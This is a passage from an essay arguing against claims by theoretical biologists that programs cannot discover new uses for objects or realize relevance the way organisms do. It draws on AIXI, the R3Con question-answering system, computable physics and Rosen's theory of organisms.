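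Roli and colleagues say that no Bayesian updating about engine blocks as paperweights will reveal that they can be used to crack coconuts. That is true if the hypotheses are only about paperweights. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* makes the stronger claim that if biology were computational, organisms could only deduce and never generalise from experience. This confuses the steps of a calculation with what the calculation is about. The robot used only arithmetic to raise its belief that a door was locked from 50% to 91%, but its conclusion was a generalisation from experience.

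The universal class doesn't fully answer Roli and colleagues, because their claim is about programs and no program can compute AIXI. But a program can work through all other programs in order, giving each more and more time, and test them against the data it has received. It will eventually test any given hypothesis, so it isn't confined to its designer's categories. Still, no program can learn every computable world, because for any program that predicts bits, another program can run it and always output the opposite. This limit isn't specific to finding new uses for objects, and it would apply to people too if a program could match their behaviour.

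Speed is a more serious difficulty. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. If success takes several steps and none of them looks like progress, the robot depends on luck. Suppose one 30-second sequence in a billion works. Trying sequences at random would take about 950 years on average. With a model of the arm, block and coconut that runs a million times faster than reality, the search would take about eight hours. Without a good model or a better way to search, the robot may never succeed in practice. The example shows that discovery can take an extremely long time, but it doesn't show that programs can't make discoveries.

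Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out the coconut trick from the block's properties and a rule about hard corners. They say this doesn't count as discovering a new use, because the use was already implicit in the information the program had. By that standard, if a program could simulate a person, human inventions would also be implicit in the person's initial state and surroundings. They can treat the two cases differently only by assuming that human thought isn't computable, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

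*The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) claims that set theory can't be applied to affordances. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses it to define them as relations between an actor, an object and an environment. The definition uses rough sets, which handle cases where the recorded properties don't settle whether something belongs to a class. Suppose a data table records only weight and hardness, and two blocks match on both, but only one has a corner that can crack a nut. From the table alone, each block possibly affords cracking, but neither certainly does. The definition makes the idea of an affordance precise, but someone still has to choose which properties to record, and it doesn't explain how an agent would think of adding "corner" to the table.

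Bodies can also change. *Emergence of Organisms* describes robots that sweep a floor with bumps near the charging sockets. One robot is dented when it hits an obstacle, and the dent happens to fit the bumps, which helps it reach the sockets faster. AIXI's class of environments includes some where the same commands have different effects after an accident. If the dent changes how the wheels turn, and the robot senses this, it can learn to use the dent. But if a population evolves eyes, no list of its ancestors' percepts will cover what its descendants see. One could describe the whole population in the bits of Orseau and Ring's world, but that would only re-encode the change, without explaining how a new sense arises or how an animal learns to use it.

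### Deciding what is relevant

An agent usually has far more information than it can use. What matters also depends on the agent. A porpoise has to deal with the flow of water around its body, while a microscopic paramecium has to drill through the same water as if it were syrup. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call the process of picking out what matters relevance realization, and argue that it isn't computation:

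1. Before an agent can solve a problem by following rules, it has to decide which features of the situation are relevant.
2. The features that might be relevant don't form a well-defined set, and relevant features have no property in common across all situations.
3. If choosing them is another problem to solve by rules, the agent must first decide what is relevant to that choice, and so on without end.
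4. So rules alone can't determine what is relevant.
5. Organisms do determine what is relevant.
6. So no program can fully capture what organisms do.

AIXI doesn't have to choose features in advance, because its hypotheses cover all of them. Suppose the robot's camera has 1,000 black-and-white pixels, which vary at random, and exactly one of them shows which button will give a reward. The robot can begin with one hypothesis for each pixel. Each trial eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so after 20 trials the chance that any wrong hypothesis remains is about one in a thousand. The robot thus learns which features are relevant, and those features don't need to have any property in common.

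This shows that an ideal agent doesn't need to solve the problem, but Jaeger and colleagues are writing about limited beings. A real robot can't consider every computable relationship among its pixels. It has to ignore most of them before it knows which ones matter, and AIXI doesn't specify how.

The endless regress is a weaker objection. It shows that an agent can't choose all its methods by using earlier ones, so some method must be there at the start. A program has such a starting point, and so does a bacterium, which inherited it from ancestors that survived. Jaeger and colleagues count a bacterium that swims towards sugar as a basic case of relevance realization, and credit the ability to trial and error over many generations. But the behaviour is easy to program: the bacterium keeps going if the sugar is increasing, and otherwise turns at random.

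They would reply that the program only mimics the bacterium, because nothing is good or bad for a program. But if relevance realization requires something to matter to the agent, a program could select the same features and take the same actions and still not count as realizing relevance, so the conclusion would no longer be about what the program can do.

Jaeger and colleagues make a better point about Bayesian methods. They doubt that experience will always correct an arbitrary prior, because circumstances rarely stay the same long enough for beliefs to settle. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors support this doubt even in a world that doesn't change. This implies that learning depends on a good starting point for both organisms and programs, but it doesn't show that a good starting point can't be a program.

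John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, proposed this theory of relevance with colleagues in 2012. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design R3Con, a system that answers questions about large collections of documents. A language model first summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others, but without its earlier summary of that document, so that it can interpret the document afresh. Next it chooses a suitable structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the documents. Finally, a program-writing agent uses the structure and the summaries to work out the answer.

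One test question was how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper report in the novel describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. The report's relevance is clear only when it is read with the captain's log, in which the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. R3Con identified all 13 victims, while all nine systems it was compared with got the deaths aboard the ship wrong. R3Con also beat the strongest of those systems by about 20 percentage points on the CorpusQA benchmark and about 8 on Loong. On CorpusQA, it did better with a small open model than Anthropic's Claude Code did with the much larger Claude Sonnet 5, at less than a third of the cost.

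These results count against Jaeger and colleagues' statement that algorithmic approaches to relevance generally get us nowhere. Nobody told R3Con that a corpse at a helm would matter, and the regress stopped after two rounds of reading. The evidence is limited, though, because Theologitis and colleagues tested their own system and used another language model as the judge. People also supplied the question and the documents, and the underlying model had learned from text whose authors had already decided what was worth writing down. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that programs can imitate parts of the process, and no benchmark can refute their claim that no program could capture all of it.

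### Would computable physics settle it?

A shorter reply to both biological arguments assumes that a program can calculate the probabilities of any physical system's future states as precisely as one likes. An organism is a physical system, so some program could reproduce the probabilities of everything the organism does, including finding uses for engine blocks and noticing what matters. If the assumption is true, at least one step in each argument must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

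Jaeger and colleagues reject the premise and offer organisms as the counterexample. They point out that physical processes aren't obviously made of discrete steps and are rarely deterministic in the way programs are. Neither point is decisive, because a program can approximate a continuous process and calculate the probabilities of a random one. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the simulation no longer tracks the organism, but it could still behave as another organism of the same kind might.

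They also insist that their account needs no new forces and agrees with the known laws of physics, although those laws alone can't explain life. In their view, what matters is how an organism's parts constrain one another. An enzyme, for example, speeds up reactions that help the cell make more enzymes. But enzymes and membranes are made of matter too, so a complete physical simulation would include them and their effects. If the simulation would still get an organism's behaviour wrong, Jaeger and colleagues need to explain where its probabilities would be wrong.

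Their main support comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that every component of an organism has its immediate cause inside the organism. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that he concluded software can't be alive, because a running program is a machine and the causes of a machine's parts lie outside it. He also argued that no computable model can capture an organism completely. Other researchers have programmed a version of his diagram of a living system, according to Roli and colleagues, who still think some behaviours will always escape any existing model.

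*Genealogies of organizational closure* describes the attempts to refute Rosen as inconclusive. It objects that one of them depends on a definition of computation that allows a program to run forever. If every computation has to end, the model is no longer computable. But it is odd to require a model of life to halt. Programs that control machines often have no final step, and Roli and colleagues themselves define algorithms to include processes that never halt. The objection also appeals to Turing's proof about halting programs, but a computer can still run a program when nobody can predict whether it will halt.

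The comparison with Gödel, which both groups of biologists make, has a similar weakness. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of a certain strength leaves some statements undecided. Roli and colleagues conclude by analogy that one can always extend a model of life to include a new behaviour but can never complete it. That may be true of models built from lists of behaviours. It doesn't follow that a simulation of the underlying physics would need the same extensions, because nobody has to list the behaviours in it.

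Even if physics is computable, organisms need not be computers. Jaeger and colleagues warn against treating a simulation of a process as the process itself, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The blog post *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, whose author also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), likewise separates using computational models to study the brain from claiming that the brain literally computes. For a claim about ability, however, matching the behaviour is enough. If a simulated brain controlled a real arm, the arm could crack a coconut.

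If the conjecture about physics is true, the reply from physics therefore rebuts the claim that no program could match an organism. But it explains very little, because a simulation of every atom in a person would be about as hard to understand as the person. Even if a suitable program exists, it may be impossible to find or run.

### Does something have to matter to the agent?

The critics also hold that a program can't want anything. Jaeger and colleagues argue that motivation comes from mortality: an organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that artificial agents are therefore not proper agents. Roli and colleagues add that an AI agent's inputs determine its outputs, so its actions don't arise from the history of its own organisation.

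In a forum discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter answers that this history is simply memory, which language models have plenty of in their trained weights and the text of the current conversation. That is a good answer to the point about inputs, since two models with different weights can respond differently to the same question. But it doesn't address self-maintenance. A language model doesn't rebuild its own hardware or have to act to stay in existence.

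One could build a robot that maintains itself by finding its own power and replacing worn parts, and that stops working for good if it fails. Roli and colleagues are open to machines made from living cells, which they don't regard as algorithmic. To explain why ordinary software couldn't control a self-repairing robot, they only repeat the claim that such organisation isn't computable. Self-maintenance also doesn't free an agent from a fixed goal. Jaeger and colleagues say that the most basic goal of every organism is to keep itself going, and one can write that goal as a utility function. They add an account of why the organism has that goal without a designer.

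Roli and colleagues consider the objection that no experiment may be able to distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They reply that their account also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and that it lets researchers ask questions that would never come up in a purely computational view. This is a good reason to study organisms as they propose, but the Legg-Hutter score depends only on what an agent does and the rewards it earns. If an imitation matched an organism in every environment, the two would be equally intelligent by that measure.
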